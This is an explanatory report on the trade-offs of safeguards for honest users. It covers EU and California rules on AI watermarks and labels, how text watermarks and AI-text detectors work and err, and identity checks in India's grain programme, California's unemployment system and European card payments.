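| Visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | None from developers; large platforms from 2027 | Content that could mislead the public, including text |

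### Small and open-weight developers

Small developers face higher costs per user, because marking and detection tools take about as much work for a thousand users as for a hundred million. EU law applies even to systems that a developer gives away. The Code offers some relief by letting providers with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users of a detection tool that is expensive to run. According to the European Commission, about half of the roughly 190 organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies. This suggests that many of these companies found signing the Code easier than proving compliance on their own.

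The EU also adjusts its maximum fines for company size. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the maximum for breaking Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher amount. The Digital Omnibus applies the lower amount to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million.

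California's penalty, as Morgan Lewis described it in August, is $5,000 per violation whatever the developer's size, and each day counts as a separate violation. A hobbyist whose image generator lacked the hidden data for 30 days could owe $150,000, which would be a trivial amount for Google. The state does let developers use another company's verification tool, so the hobbyist doesn't have to build one.

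Open-weight developers also face a technical problem, because a text watermark usually works in the software that picks each word, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can replace that software. The first draft of the Code suggested building the mark into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but the final version softened its requirements for models. Someone misusing a model can therefore often remove the mark easily, while an honest developer still has to build, test and document it.

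California doesn't require developers to monitor everyone who downloads a model. If they know that an identifiable licensee has changed a system so that it no longer complies, they have 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. But from January 2027, websites that host AI systems may not knowingly offer ones without the hidden marks. A small developer that can't add them could lose its main way of reaching users, even if none of them has misled anyone.

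The California law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology until January 2029. After that, the hidden data must record that the content came from such a system. This could explain why a person who has lost their voice uses a synthetic one, but anyone who checked the recording would also learn that the speaker may have a disability.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to hide a pattern in these choices.

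Before each word, the software combines a secret key with the previous word. It uses the result as the seed of a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into favoured words, say 25%, and the rest. The software then raises the odds of the favoured words. If the model is equally likely to choose "grey" or "overcast" and only "grey" is favoured, a sevenfold increase in its odds raises its chance from 50% to 88%. A word that the model would almost never use stays rare even at seven times its original odds. The software makes a new split for the next word, so a reader doesn't see the same favoured words repeatedly.

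To test a text, a detector with the key rebuilds the list for each word and counts how many of the words were favoured. It doesn't need the model or the user's prompt. Text by someone who doesn't have the key should contain about 25% favoured words. In a passage of 200 words, that makes 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.12. If the detector finds 80, then

z = (80 − 50) ÷ 6.12 = 4.9

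so the count is 4.9 standard deviations above what chance would produce. On the usual bell-curve approximation, an unwatermarked text would score this high about once in two million tries. The approximation is poor so far from the average, and an exact calculation gives about one in 450,000. A university that tested a million honest 200-word passages at this threshold would wrongly flag about two.

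This false-positive rate can be calculated because the key, not the writer, determines the 25%. A novelist, a child and a Chinese engineer writing in English all use favoured words about a quarter of the time because none of them knows the list. The calculation assumes that each word is independent evidence, so a well-designed detector counts a repeated phrase only once. The examiner must also allow for multiple tests, since checking the same passage against 20 companies' keys raises the chance of a false match to about one in 22,000.

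A style-based detector has no equivalent of the 25%. Its developer can only estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing by testing it on a sample, and the rate may be quite different for people whose writing wasn't included.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text to comply with EU law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says it uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would do equally well, software normally picks one using a random number. Claude's software derives that number from a key and the few preceding words. The method has no list of favoured words, so alternatives such as "grey" and "overcast" each come up about as often as they otherwise would. Someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a text match those the key would have produced.

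The watermark doesn't identify the user, the organisation or the conversation, so it intrudes less on privacy than the identity checks do. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company has no lasting way to limit it to Europe, so a user in Brazil gets a watermark that only EU law requires.

How much watermarking affects honest users depends on how much of the wording Claude chooses. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could leave an AI watermark on them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but that a translation carries the full watermark.

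The favoured-word test shows how large this difference can be. The table uses assumed rates of favoured words, 40% among the words the AI chooses, as in the example above, and 25% among the words the person chooses. Claude's own test would give different numbers but the same pattern.

| Text | Words the AI chose | Expected z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, light proofreading | 20 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 words, light proofreading | 200 | 1.5 |
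| 2,000 words, half rewritten | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| 2,000 words, translated | 2,000 | 15.5 |

If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, a watermark detector will give the strongest possible result, while an equally original paper written in English will show almost no trace of the watermark if Claude only fixes the commas. Anthropic says that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, but a hurried journal editor may not read that warning. The burden would then fall mostly on people who don't write easily in English.

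Few people can check a text for themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes text detection as a private preview, open to applications from regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that need to check their own output. Anyone can use the company's free web tool for files, but the tool does not check text, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

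There is good reason to restrict the text detector, since anyone with unlimited access could keep changing a passage until the mark disappeared. The law firm PLMJ reports that, under the EU Code, only specialists get access to less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text. But the restriction means that a university may be able to test a student's essay when the student can't. The student then has no independent way to check the result if the university finds a mark. Even finding no mark wouldn't prove that the student wrote the essay without AI, because the text might come from another company's model or from heavily paraphrased Claude output.

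Anthropic's two pages on the watermark give no false-positive rate. The company could calculate one for any detection threshold, and an accused student would need it to judge how much weight a positive result deserves.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality. In its own tests, it found no change in content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind, which watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers and found no statistically significant change in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate DeepMind study, people compared answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

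Independent researchers have found performance losses with other watermarks. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2024), in *Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks*, tested methods that favour some words over others. Performance fell by 10% to 20% on average in classification tasks, and by 5% to 15% in longer tasks such as translation. However, Piet and colleagues (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that the favoured-word method could mark text from a Llama 2 chat model with no perceptible loss of quality, and that the watermark could be detected within 100 tokens.

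Both results can be right, because the loss depends on the task and on how strongly the software pushes the favoured words. A push that only replaces "grey" with "overcast" in a story can change "yes" to "no" in a one-word answer. Claude's method should do less damage, since it doesn't push the model towards a fixed part of the vocabulary. Anthropic adds that the watermark has no effect where only one word is right.

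The company's claim is therefore plausible for ordinary prose, but its evidence is weaker for specialised work. Most users never rate an answer, and those who do might not notice one badly chosen term in a long contract. A better test would be to give a model the same professional tasks with the watermark on and off and have outsiders score the results.

### What people lose by disclosing AI use

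A visible AI label affects how readers see a text, while a hidden watermark usually doesn't, because most readers never learn of it. Across 13 experiments, *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16% lower when the professor admitted using AI for grading. The loss persisted when the disclosure said that a human had checked the work, or that AI had only helped with proofreading. Trust fell even more when someone else exposed the person's AI use.

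If being caught using AI reduces trust one and a half times as much as disclosing it, someone who cares only about their reputation does better to keep quiet unless the chance of being caught is above two in three. Voluntary labels therefore tend to penalise honest users and not those who hide their AI use. A reliable watermark could reduce this unfairness by making hidden use easier to detect, but only for readers who have access to the detector.

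Disclosing AI use also harms some people more than others. Acar and colleagues (2025), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, asked 1,026 engineers to assess identical computer code. The engineers rated its author's competence 9% lower on average if they thought the author had used AI. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men.

In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Cheong and colleagues ran a similar test with a human-written news article, varying the author's stated race and gender and whether a note disclosed AI help. Human readers and language models both rated the article lower when it had the note. The human readers' penalty didn't depend on the author's race or gender. The language models rated the article higher when its author was described as a woman or Black, but only without the note. The two studies had different results on whether human judges treat groups differently, and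 they looked at different kinds of work. Neither gives a reason to assume that a uniform labelling rule burdens everyone equally.

Readers have good reason to want to know when AI was used, especially when a video appears to show an event that never happened. But a label that says how something was made doesn't tell them whether it is true. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones among nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain, although the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

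The EU's rule for visible labels handles this fairly well. It concentrates on deepfakes, which people can usually decide whether to believe once they know how they were made, and exempts text that an editor has checked. A newspaper with an editor can use that exemption easily. A volunteer who writes a local news blog alone can also qualify by reviewing their own text and taking responsibility for it, but must document how they do this if they sign the Code.

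### Real photographs labelled as AI

In May 2024 Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Photographers soon found it on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, told TechCrunch that Instagram had labelled one of his pictures and that he couldn't remove the label. He suspected it came from the way he had saved the file after using Adobe's cropping tool.

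Meta's system based the label on metadata that editing programs add to a file when someone uses certain AI tools, not on how the pictures looked. The photography site PetaPixel found that removing a small speck with Adobe's generative fill was enough to trigger the label. The metadata could be accurate, because the photographer had used an AI tool, but the words "Made with AI" gave viewers a false impression of the picture.

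An AI label can be a serious accusation against a news photographer, since editors and readers pay for evidence that something happened. But someone with a fully invented picture could avoid the label by taking a screenshot of it, which removes the metadata. Anthropic warns that screenshots can also remove the marks Claude adds to files.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the notice on pictures that people had only edited with AI into a menu, but kept it in view on AI-generated pictures. This reduced the harm to photographers without improving detection. It also made the notice easier to miss on a real photograph that someone had edited to deceive.

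The EU's optional icons also separate fully AI-generated content from content that AI has modified. Freshfields reports that people in user tests noticed and understood the icons better with a word such as "modified" on them. But a viewer who sees that word on a war photograph can't tell whether the photographer removed dust or a body. A short description of the edit would protect honest photographers better than either icon, but the editing program would have to record what changed.

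### Accused without using AI

Early AI-text detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to produce predictable words, so these detectors treated predictable writing as a sign of AI. People with a small vocabulary in a second language also write predictably, so the detectors could mistake their writing for AI text.

In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, but only about 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the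 vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average error rate fell to about 12%, which suggests that students could use AI to reduce their risk of being flagged.

These numbers are out of date for the best detectors, which have improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. The most accurate, Pangram, wrongly flagged almost no medium or long human passages and about 1% or fewer of the short ones. Only Pangram could keep false positives to one in 200 and still catch nearly all the AI text. The open-source detector wrongly flagged about 30% or more of the human passages, so a teacher who picks a free tool may get results as bad as those of 2023.

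The study used texts such as news, novels, reviews and résumés, not coursework by students writing in a second language. It shows that a low average error rate is possible, but a university would still need to test a detector on essays like its own students'. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the EU Code leaves detection of unmarked AI content optional because such methods are not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

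A small error rate adds up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and the errors are random, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At an error rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.4%. But the errors probably aren't random. Someone whose natural style resembles AI output can get flagged repeatedly, and a teacher may take the second flag as confirmation of the first.

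The accusations can do lasting harm. In October 2025 Australia's ABC News reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Based on the ABC's total, that would be about 1,500 cases. Not all of those students were necessarily innocent, since some may have used AI without leaving enough proof. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes she missed out on a position because of it.

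### Proving authorship

A flagged student often has to prove that they didn't use AI. Unlike a plagiarism report, a detector's score doesn't identify a copied source that the student could dispute. The Australian university asked some students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories, which can reveal details of a person's health, religion or relationships.

*A New Headache for Honest Students* (Holtermann, *New York Times*, 2025) describes Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who got a zero after a detector flagged her assignment. She sent her professor 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes from her drafts, and the professor restored her grade. She recorded her screen for 93 minutes while writing a later assignment, in case it was flagged too.

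Burrell could clear herself because her word processor had saved her drafts. A student who drafts on paper, shares a computer or writes offline may have much less evidence. A person who writes quickly in one sitting may also have a revision history that looks suspicious. A cheat can produce a convincing history by slowly retyping a chatbot's answer.

Keeping such records also takes time from students whom no detector ever flags. If 20,000 students each write eight essays a year and spend an extra half-hour per essay on evidence, that adds up to 80,000 hours a year. A more accurate detector would reduce that time only if students knew about it and trusted it.

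Some universities have stopped using AI-text detectors. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector made by Turnitin, a company that checks essays for plagiarism, in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that at the company's claimed error rate of 1%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them as AI-written. The Australian Catholic University dropped the same tool in March 2025.

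Teachers who give up detectors can still ask students to explain their work in person or write under supervision. Both methods give better evidence of what a student knows, but they take more staff time and can disadvantage students who are anxious speakers or need assistive software to write. Teachers who keep detectors could have a short conversation with each flagged student, which would take much less staff time than an oral exam for everyone, as long as they treat the flag as a reason to ask and not as proof.

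## Identity checks against benefit fraud: India and California

None of the safeguards described so far has had a randomised trial that measured both the misuse it stopped and the honest people it shut out. Universities that switch off their AI-text detectors rarely learn how many cheats they then miss or how many innocent students they spare, and AI developers have a similar problem. Welfare programmes have used identity checks for much longer, and researchers ran such a trial in one Indian state. The fraud there had nothing to do with AI, but as with some AI safeguards, people had to prove who they were before they could get something they needed.

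### The trial in Jharkhand

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies fingerprint checks in India's largest social protection programme, which supplies subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Some of the grain never reaches them because dealers can sell it for more on the open market, a loss economists call leakage. Identity checks can cause exclusion errors, in which entitled people are refused a benefit or service.

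The check relied on Aadhaar, India's national ID system, which gives each resident a number tied to their fingerprints and iris scans. Someone from the household pressed a finger on a machine in the shop, which compared the print with the national database. This worked only if the household had linked an Aadhaar number to its ration card.

The government of Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, let the researchers randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts, home to about 15 million people, introduced the check. About two-thirds of them introduced it first, and the rest served as a control group. Since the order was random, a later difference between the two groups was probably due to the check.

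The researchers measured leakage as the difference between the amount of grain sent to shops, according to government records, and the amount several thousand households said they had received. The survey also covered people who had gone home with nothing, whom a count of successful fingerprint scans would miss.

On its own, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage. It can stop a dealer from claiming grain for a person who doesn't exist, but not from giving a real customer four kilos and recording five. The state also kept sending grain to shops without using the new transaction records, so dealers who diverted grain faced little risk from them.

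Honest households did lose something. In the 2020 working-paper version of the study, the average household's cost of collecting its grain rose slightly, and the average change in grain received was too small to distinguish from zero. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits.

The average for all households obscured a loss that fell on a minority, as an overall false-positive rate can. The 10% is also an average. Every unlinked household may have got slightly less, or one in ten may have got nothing. A family that gets nothing for a month is much worse off than any of ten families that each get a little less.

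### When the state used the data

The state later began using the transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop, a practice called reconciliation. If a shop had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 80, it should have had 20 left, so the state could send 20 fewer the next month.

Reconciliation gave dealers a reason not to steal, but it could also leave customers without grain because of earlier thefts. Suppose a dealer had secretly sold 20 sacks a month for five months. The records would show 100 sacks in a storeroom that was empty. If the state charged the dealer for the theft by deducting all 100 from the next delivery, the shop would have nothing to sell its customers that month.

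Leakage fell a great deal after reconciliation began, and so did the benefits households received. The evidence is weaker than for the fingerprint check because the state didn't randomise which areas went first. The researchers had to compare periods before and after the change, so something else happening at the same time could explain part of the fall.

In the working paper, between roughly a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain sent out was grain that households stopped receiving, depending on the area. The rest was reduced leakage. If s is the households' share of the reduction, then

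households' loss per rupee of leakage stopped = s ÷ (1 − s)

If a fifth of the government's saving was grain that households lost, they lost about 25 paise (hundredths of a rupee) for each rupee of leakage stopped. If it was a third, they lost about 50. For each rupee of the total saving, they lost 20 or 33 paise. These figures hold only if reconciliation caused the entire change and a kilo of grain is worth the same whether a household or a dealer loses it. They exclude wasted trips to the shop and the effects of hunger.

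On these figures, the reform saved more money from theft than it took from beneficiaries, but that may not justify it, since the households were poor. At the higher estimate, the gain disappears if a rupee lost by a poor household matters more than twice as much as a rupee of theft prevented.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. This counts a person who missed one month the same as a person who went without for much longer, so it measures how many people were harmed but not how badly. The state could probably have avoided some of this harm by linking more ration cards before requiring fingerprints, and by pursuing dealers for old missing stock instead of deducting it from their customers' next delivery.

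### California's wave of false claims

California had the opposite problem in 2020. Its unemployment insurance agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), first paid out too easily and then stopped paying too abruptly. The state's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February to 16.2% in April, when the EDD received nearly 2.4 million claims, about 13 times as many as a year earlier.

Congress had also made false claims more profitable. A new federal programme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their earnings. It let them claim for past weeks, and another measure added $600 a week to everyone's benefits until July. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) describes a claimant whose identity EDD could never confirm. The claimant applied in August, reported being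 out of work since February, and received almost $22,000 in back payments.

Many of the warning signs were obvious. More than 1,700 claims came from a single address. EDD estimated it had paid about $810 million to some 45,000 people whose details matched those of prisoners. By 2016, 35 states were checking claims against state prison records, but California was not.

The California State Auditor found that from March to December 2020, EDD paid about $10.4 billion, out of $111 billion in total, on claims from people whose identity it later couldn't confirm. EDD's controls stopped an estimated $12.8 billion in additional payments. By late January 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021), EDD had confirmed more than $11 billion in fraud and was investigating another $19 billion in suspect payments.

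This fraud also harmed honest people. People whose identities were stolen might get a tax bill for benefits they never received, or discover the false claim only when they lost their own job and applied. EDD had one employee to assess fraud reports, and that position became vacant in July. From April to October, EDD responded to less than 2% of the reports made through its website.

A control that EDD removed early in the pandemic gives a rough measure of what loosening a check can do. The control stopped payments while EDD confirmed a claimant's identity. EDD removed it to pay people faster, and managers wrongly believed that other controls would still catch the suspect claims. Until it restored the control in August, EDD paid about $490 million on 93,000 claims from people whose identity it later confirmed, and more than $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims that it never could confirm.

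Most of the people who benefited from the looser rule were honest, but about two-thirds of the money went to suspect claims. Suspect claims averaged about $13,000 each, compared with about $5,300 for honest ones. The looser rule was an expensive mistake, because most of the honest claimants would eventually have been paid without it.

### Payments stopped before anyone was told

In September 2020, EDD told Bank of America to freeze about 344,000 of the debit cards on which it paid benefits. EDD had no plan for unfreezing those that belonged to legitimate claimants. News organisations soon reported on people who couldn't pay bills or feed their families, and EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all the cards. The bank refused, citing its duty under federal law to prevent fraud, and insisted that EDD first confirm each person's identity. An outside consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts to be at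 low risk of fraud. By 10 December, EDD had confirmed the identities of about 7,500 people.

A larger suspension followed around New Year. EDD had a contractor search nearly ten million pandemic claims for signs of fraud, and stopped payment on those the contractor flagged. EDD suspended 1.4 million claims and began to notify people only on 6 January, after their payments had stopped, according to *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (January 2021) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's budget adviser. Most claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, a private company that checks photos of documents and faces.

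*Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a later study by the Legislative Analyst's Office, puts the number of flagged claims at 1.1 million. Of these, 600,000 (about 55%) turned out to be legitimate, and restoring their payments took several weeks.

The average state benefit was about $330 a week, and the federal government was adding $300. If the suspended claimants received similar amounts and waited three weeks, each went without about $1,900, for a total of about $1.1 billion in late payments. A delay is less harmful than losing the money altogether, but a person with no wages or savings may have to borrow at high interest or fall behind on the rent.

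The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested in January that EDD could have warned people and given them three weeks to prove their identity before it stopped paying. This would have spared most honest claimants the interruption. But if all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and still being paid at the same rate, the extra three weeks would have paid fraudsters about $945 million, or nearly $1,600 for each honest person spared. The real cost would have been lower, because some of the unconfirmed claimants were honest and some of the claims were probably no longer active. It would have been cheaper to keep paying only the claimants whom the contractor rated as low risk while they completed the check.

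How much fraud to accept in order to avoid such errors is partly a matter of values. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) reports a survey in which Americans would accept about 192 ineligible recipients to avoid shutting out 1,000 eligible ones. At that rate, sparing California's 600,000 honest claimants would justify paying about 115,000 dishonest ones. If most of the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent, respondents would presumably have supported the suspension. The case for it is stronger still because respondents were judging people who never get their benefits, while most of the Californians got theirs late. Even so, this doesn't excuse the lack of warning or the slow repair.

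### Silence counted as fraud

California officials often treated failure to respond to an identity check as evidence of fraud. This is partly reasonable, since a thief who has only a stolen Social Security number usually can't produce the victim's passport. But honest people also fail to respond, because they miss an email, find a new job or give up. The share of people who confirmed their identity therefore varied greatly between groups and over time.

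| Group asked to confirm | Number | Confirmed or replied |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen debit cards, by February 2021 | about 350,000 | 5% confirmed |
| Claims suspended around New Year, by 16 February 2021 | 1.4 million | 30% cleared through ID.me |
| The same suspension, as counted in August 2022 | 1.1 million | 55% confirmed |
| Disability claims, asked to use ID.me, 2022 | about 159,000 | 6% confirmed |
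| Disability claims, asked by post, 2022 | about 181,000 | about 20% replied |

The 5% comes from a letter to a legislator in which the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021), EDD's parent agency, said the other 334,000 card holders were suspected of fraud. But the consultant had rated 21% of the same cards as low risk, and EDD was confirming people very slowly, so the 5% partly reflected EDD's backlog.

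The 30% was also an early count. When the agency wrote, about 450,000 of the instruction emails were still unopened. Of the 635,000 people who had opened theirs, ID.me had cleared about 416,000, or roughly two-thirds. The agency said that ID.me users normally had their claims restored within two or three days of EDD learning that they had passed. Getting through ID.me often took longer. KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021) describes notoriously long waits, which led EDD to extend the deadline from 10 days to 30.

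A year later, criminals used doctors' stolen credentials to file false disability claims. The Employment Development Department suspended 345,000 claims, according to its figures from early 2022. When few claimants responded, the department wrote that the low response rates "continue to confirm" that most of the claims were likely fraud. That may well have been true, because the department had strong evidence of a specific scheme. But the people suspended in January 2021 had also looked mostly fraudulent until more of them managed to respond.

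EDD's use of the post was even harder to defend. It could ask claimants for documents just because they had given a middle initial where their driver's licence had the full middle name. During the pandemic it disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, because people hadn't supplied extra information in time or staff hadn't processed it. Each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and less than 1% of callers to EDD's call centres reached a member of staff.

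About 200,000 of these people appealed and 78% of them won, so EDD had wrongly disqualified at least 156,000 people, each of whom had to go through a legal process to get their money. The 78% rate can't be applied to all 3.4 million, because honest people are much more likely to appeal.

### The case for the checks

EDD had good reasons for much of what it did. In its reply to the auditor, the Employment Development Department (2021) wrote that California had gone from record employment to record unemployment "seemingly overnight", and it accepted all seven of the auditor's recommendations on fraud. It had also relaxed its eligibility checks in the spring of 2020 so that people would get paid, but the US Department of Labor later ruled that this broke federal requirements.

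The best evidence for identity checks in American unemployment insurance comes from *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary draft that compares states using data on 35 million debit card transactions. Between March 2020 and September 2021, 29 states began, at different times, to use outside companies to verify identity. The researchers grouped cards by how suspicious they looked, then compared how payments to each group changed when a state introduced its check.

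Payments to the most suspicious cards fell by 40% relative to ordinary ones. The researchers found no significant fall in payments to ordinary cards. They calculate that the checks would have saved $12.6 billion nationwide if every state had used them from the start of the pandemic. They also note that most people could complete a check within ten minutes.

This is encouraging, but it can't rule out serious harm to a minority. A short delay or the exclusion of a few people in a hundred might not show up in payments to such a large group. The method can also misclassify honest people who handle money in unusual ways. Quick cash withdrawals and transfers abroad were among the signs that marked a card as suspicious, but an immigrant without a bank account might do both to pay rent and support relatives. If the identity check shut that person out, the study would count the exclusion as fraud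 prevented.

Who pays for fraud also affects how strict an agency should be. The Legislative Analyst's Office cites an official estimate of about $20 billion in suspected fraud during the pandemic, about 94% of it in temporary programmes funded entirely by the federal government. The other $1.3 billion was in the state's own programme. The office thinks the true figure there could be as low as $100 million, because the estimate counted people who never replied to EDD as frauds.

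The office estimates that EDD's wrongful denials in the same programme deprive eligible workers of $500 million to $1 billion a year. One ordinary year of these denials may therefore have cost workers more than identity thieves took from the state's own programme during the whole pandemic. The office says this is partly because employers fund state benefits and pay higher taxes when their former workers claim, which gives them a reason to want fewer claims approved.

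EDD had never measured whether its controls worked, so it couldn't show which were worth having. The auditor asked the legislature to require EDD to measure this twice a year and drop any that didn't work.

### A second debit-card filter

Bank of America, acting on its own, introduced a separate fraud filter in the autumn of 2020 that automatically froze accounts meeting a few simple conditions. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, found in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that the filter had replaced reasonable investigations and harmed thousands of legitimate cardholders. People spent hours on hold, day after day, and the bank often sent them back to EDD, which it knew was overwhelmed.

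In 2022 two regulators fined the bank a total of $225 million. It also had to repay the money it had wrongly denied people and compensate them for the harm caused while their accounts were frozen. This moved much of the cost of its errors back to the bank, but only a year or more later, too late for someone who missed three weeks of rent in early 2021 and needed help then.

Some states have since made their checks easier to pass, even as the checks became more common. The Beeck Center's *Digital Benefits Network Releases Updated Data on Digital Identity in Public Benefits* counted 42 online benefit applications that required proof of identity in 2024, up from 37 in 2023. But more unemployment agencies were letting people verify in person, for example at a post office. Trained staff can help someone whose phone camera doesn't work or whose face scan fails, although this is less useful to people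 who live far from an office.

### What applies to AI access checks

AI companies could copy the Jharkhand trial. Anthropic, which asks some Claude users for a government ID, could introduce a new check for randomly chosen groups of accounts first, then survey people in all the groups, including those who lost access. It would learn how many honest users the check shut out, and whether they were disproportionately people without a passport, older people or users in certain countries.

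Measuring the misuse prevented would be much harder. The researchers in Jharkhand could compare the grain that left the government's stores with the grain that reached households, but nobody has a similar record of all the misuse of a chatbot. Serious misuse is also rare. If a check halved the number of attempts to build a biological weapon from two a year to one, no trial of a practical size could detect the difference.

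Fingerprint checks in the Indian trial confirmed that customers were real, but they didn't stop dealers from cheating those customers. Likewise, an ID check on an AI account can confirm who the user is without stopping them from misusing the model.

California's figures suggest that companies should be cautious about inferring misuse from a lack of appeals. If an AI company suspends 1,000 accounts and only 50 users complete its identity check, some of the other 950 may be legitimate users who had no suitable document, missed the email or moved to a competitor. The company could test this by contacting a random sample of the 950 and offering them help with the check.

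Each wrongful exclusion is usually less harmful on an AI service than in a welfare programme. A person who loses a Claude account can usually switch to another model on the same day, and will rarely go hungry as a result. An unemployed Californian couldn't claim the same benefit from another state agency, and the CFPB found that people couldn't switch away from Bank of America either.

False claims were also far more common in California than serious misuse is likely to be on an AI service. The claims flagged around New Year 2021 included 1.2 confirmed honest claimants for each unconfirmed one, while the classifier in the running example wrongly blocks 53 honest requests for each misuse it catches. An AI company that uses a similar filter to decide whom to suspend should expect a much larger share of the suspended users to be honest than in California, even if its filter is better than California's.

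The amount at stake in each mistake also differs. State law capped regular unemployment benefits at $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, so a false claim could take at most $11,700 before any federal additions. Even the claimant who got six months of back payments took about $22,000. An agency that knows the most it can lose on one claim can sensibly pay low-risk people first and check them afterwards. An AI company can do the same where the likely misuse is spam or a shared subscription, but not where a single wrongly admitted user might get help with a pathogen, because a later check could come too late.

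## Payment checks, CAPTCHAs and computational puzzles

Banks count fraud, and European regulators collect their figures twice a year, whereas nobody can count all the misuse of a chatbot. Countries also have different rules on who bears the loss when a payment check fails, so comparing them can show how those rules change what banks do. There is less evidence about the puzzles websites use to keep out software, but researchers have measured how long people take to solve them.

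### Europe's second check on payments

European law requires a bank or card issuer to confirm many electronic payments through strong customer authentication, which checks two of three things: something the payer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A thief who has only a stolen card number fails the check.

The rule has many exemptions, including contactless purchases, small online payments, parking meters and payees the customer has already approved. A provider with a low fraud rate can also skip the check on online payments of up to €500 that its software rates as low-risk. A provider that uses an exemption is liable for any unauthorised payment that results, so it has a reason to spare honest customers the check only when it trusts its own assessment of the risk.

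According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, providers applied the check to 64% of electronic card payments by value in 2024 but only 40% by number, so most small purchases went through without it.

Within the European Economic Area (EEA), the fraud rate on card payments without the check was twice the rate on payments with it. When the payee's provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require the check, the card fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate. Neither comparison measures how much fraud the check prevents, because thieves choose shops where they expect weak checks, and cross-border payments differ from domestic ones in other ways. Bank transfers with the check even had more fraud than those without it, probably because providers exempt the safest transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts.

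In 2024 fraudsters took 0.08% to 0.09% of the value of online card payments that skipped the check under the low-risk exemption, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments. The software seems to pick out payments that are no riskier without the check than the average remote payment. That saves honest customers time, though the fraud rate on these payments might be lower still with the check.

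Criminals have also adapted by persuading people to make payments themselves. This kind of fraud made up 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Fingerprint checks can't stop it, because the real account holder is approving the payment.

### Honest payments that fail

A false decline is a genuine purchase that a bank or shop refuses because it suspects fraud. The EBA and ECB's figures cover fraud and losses, but not false declines or purchases that people abandon during a check. Most well-known estimates of these come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

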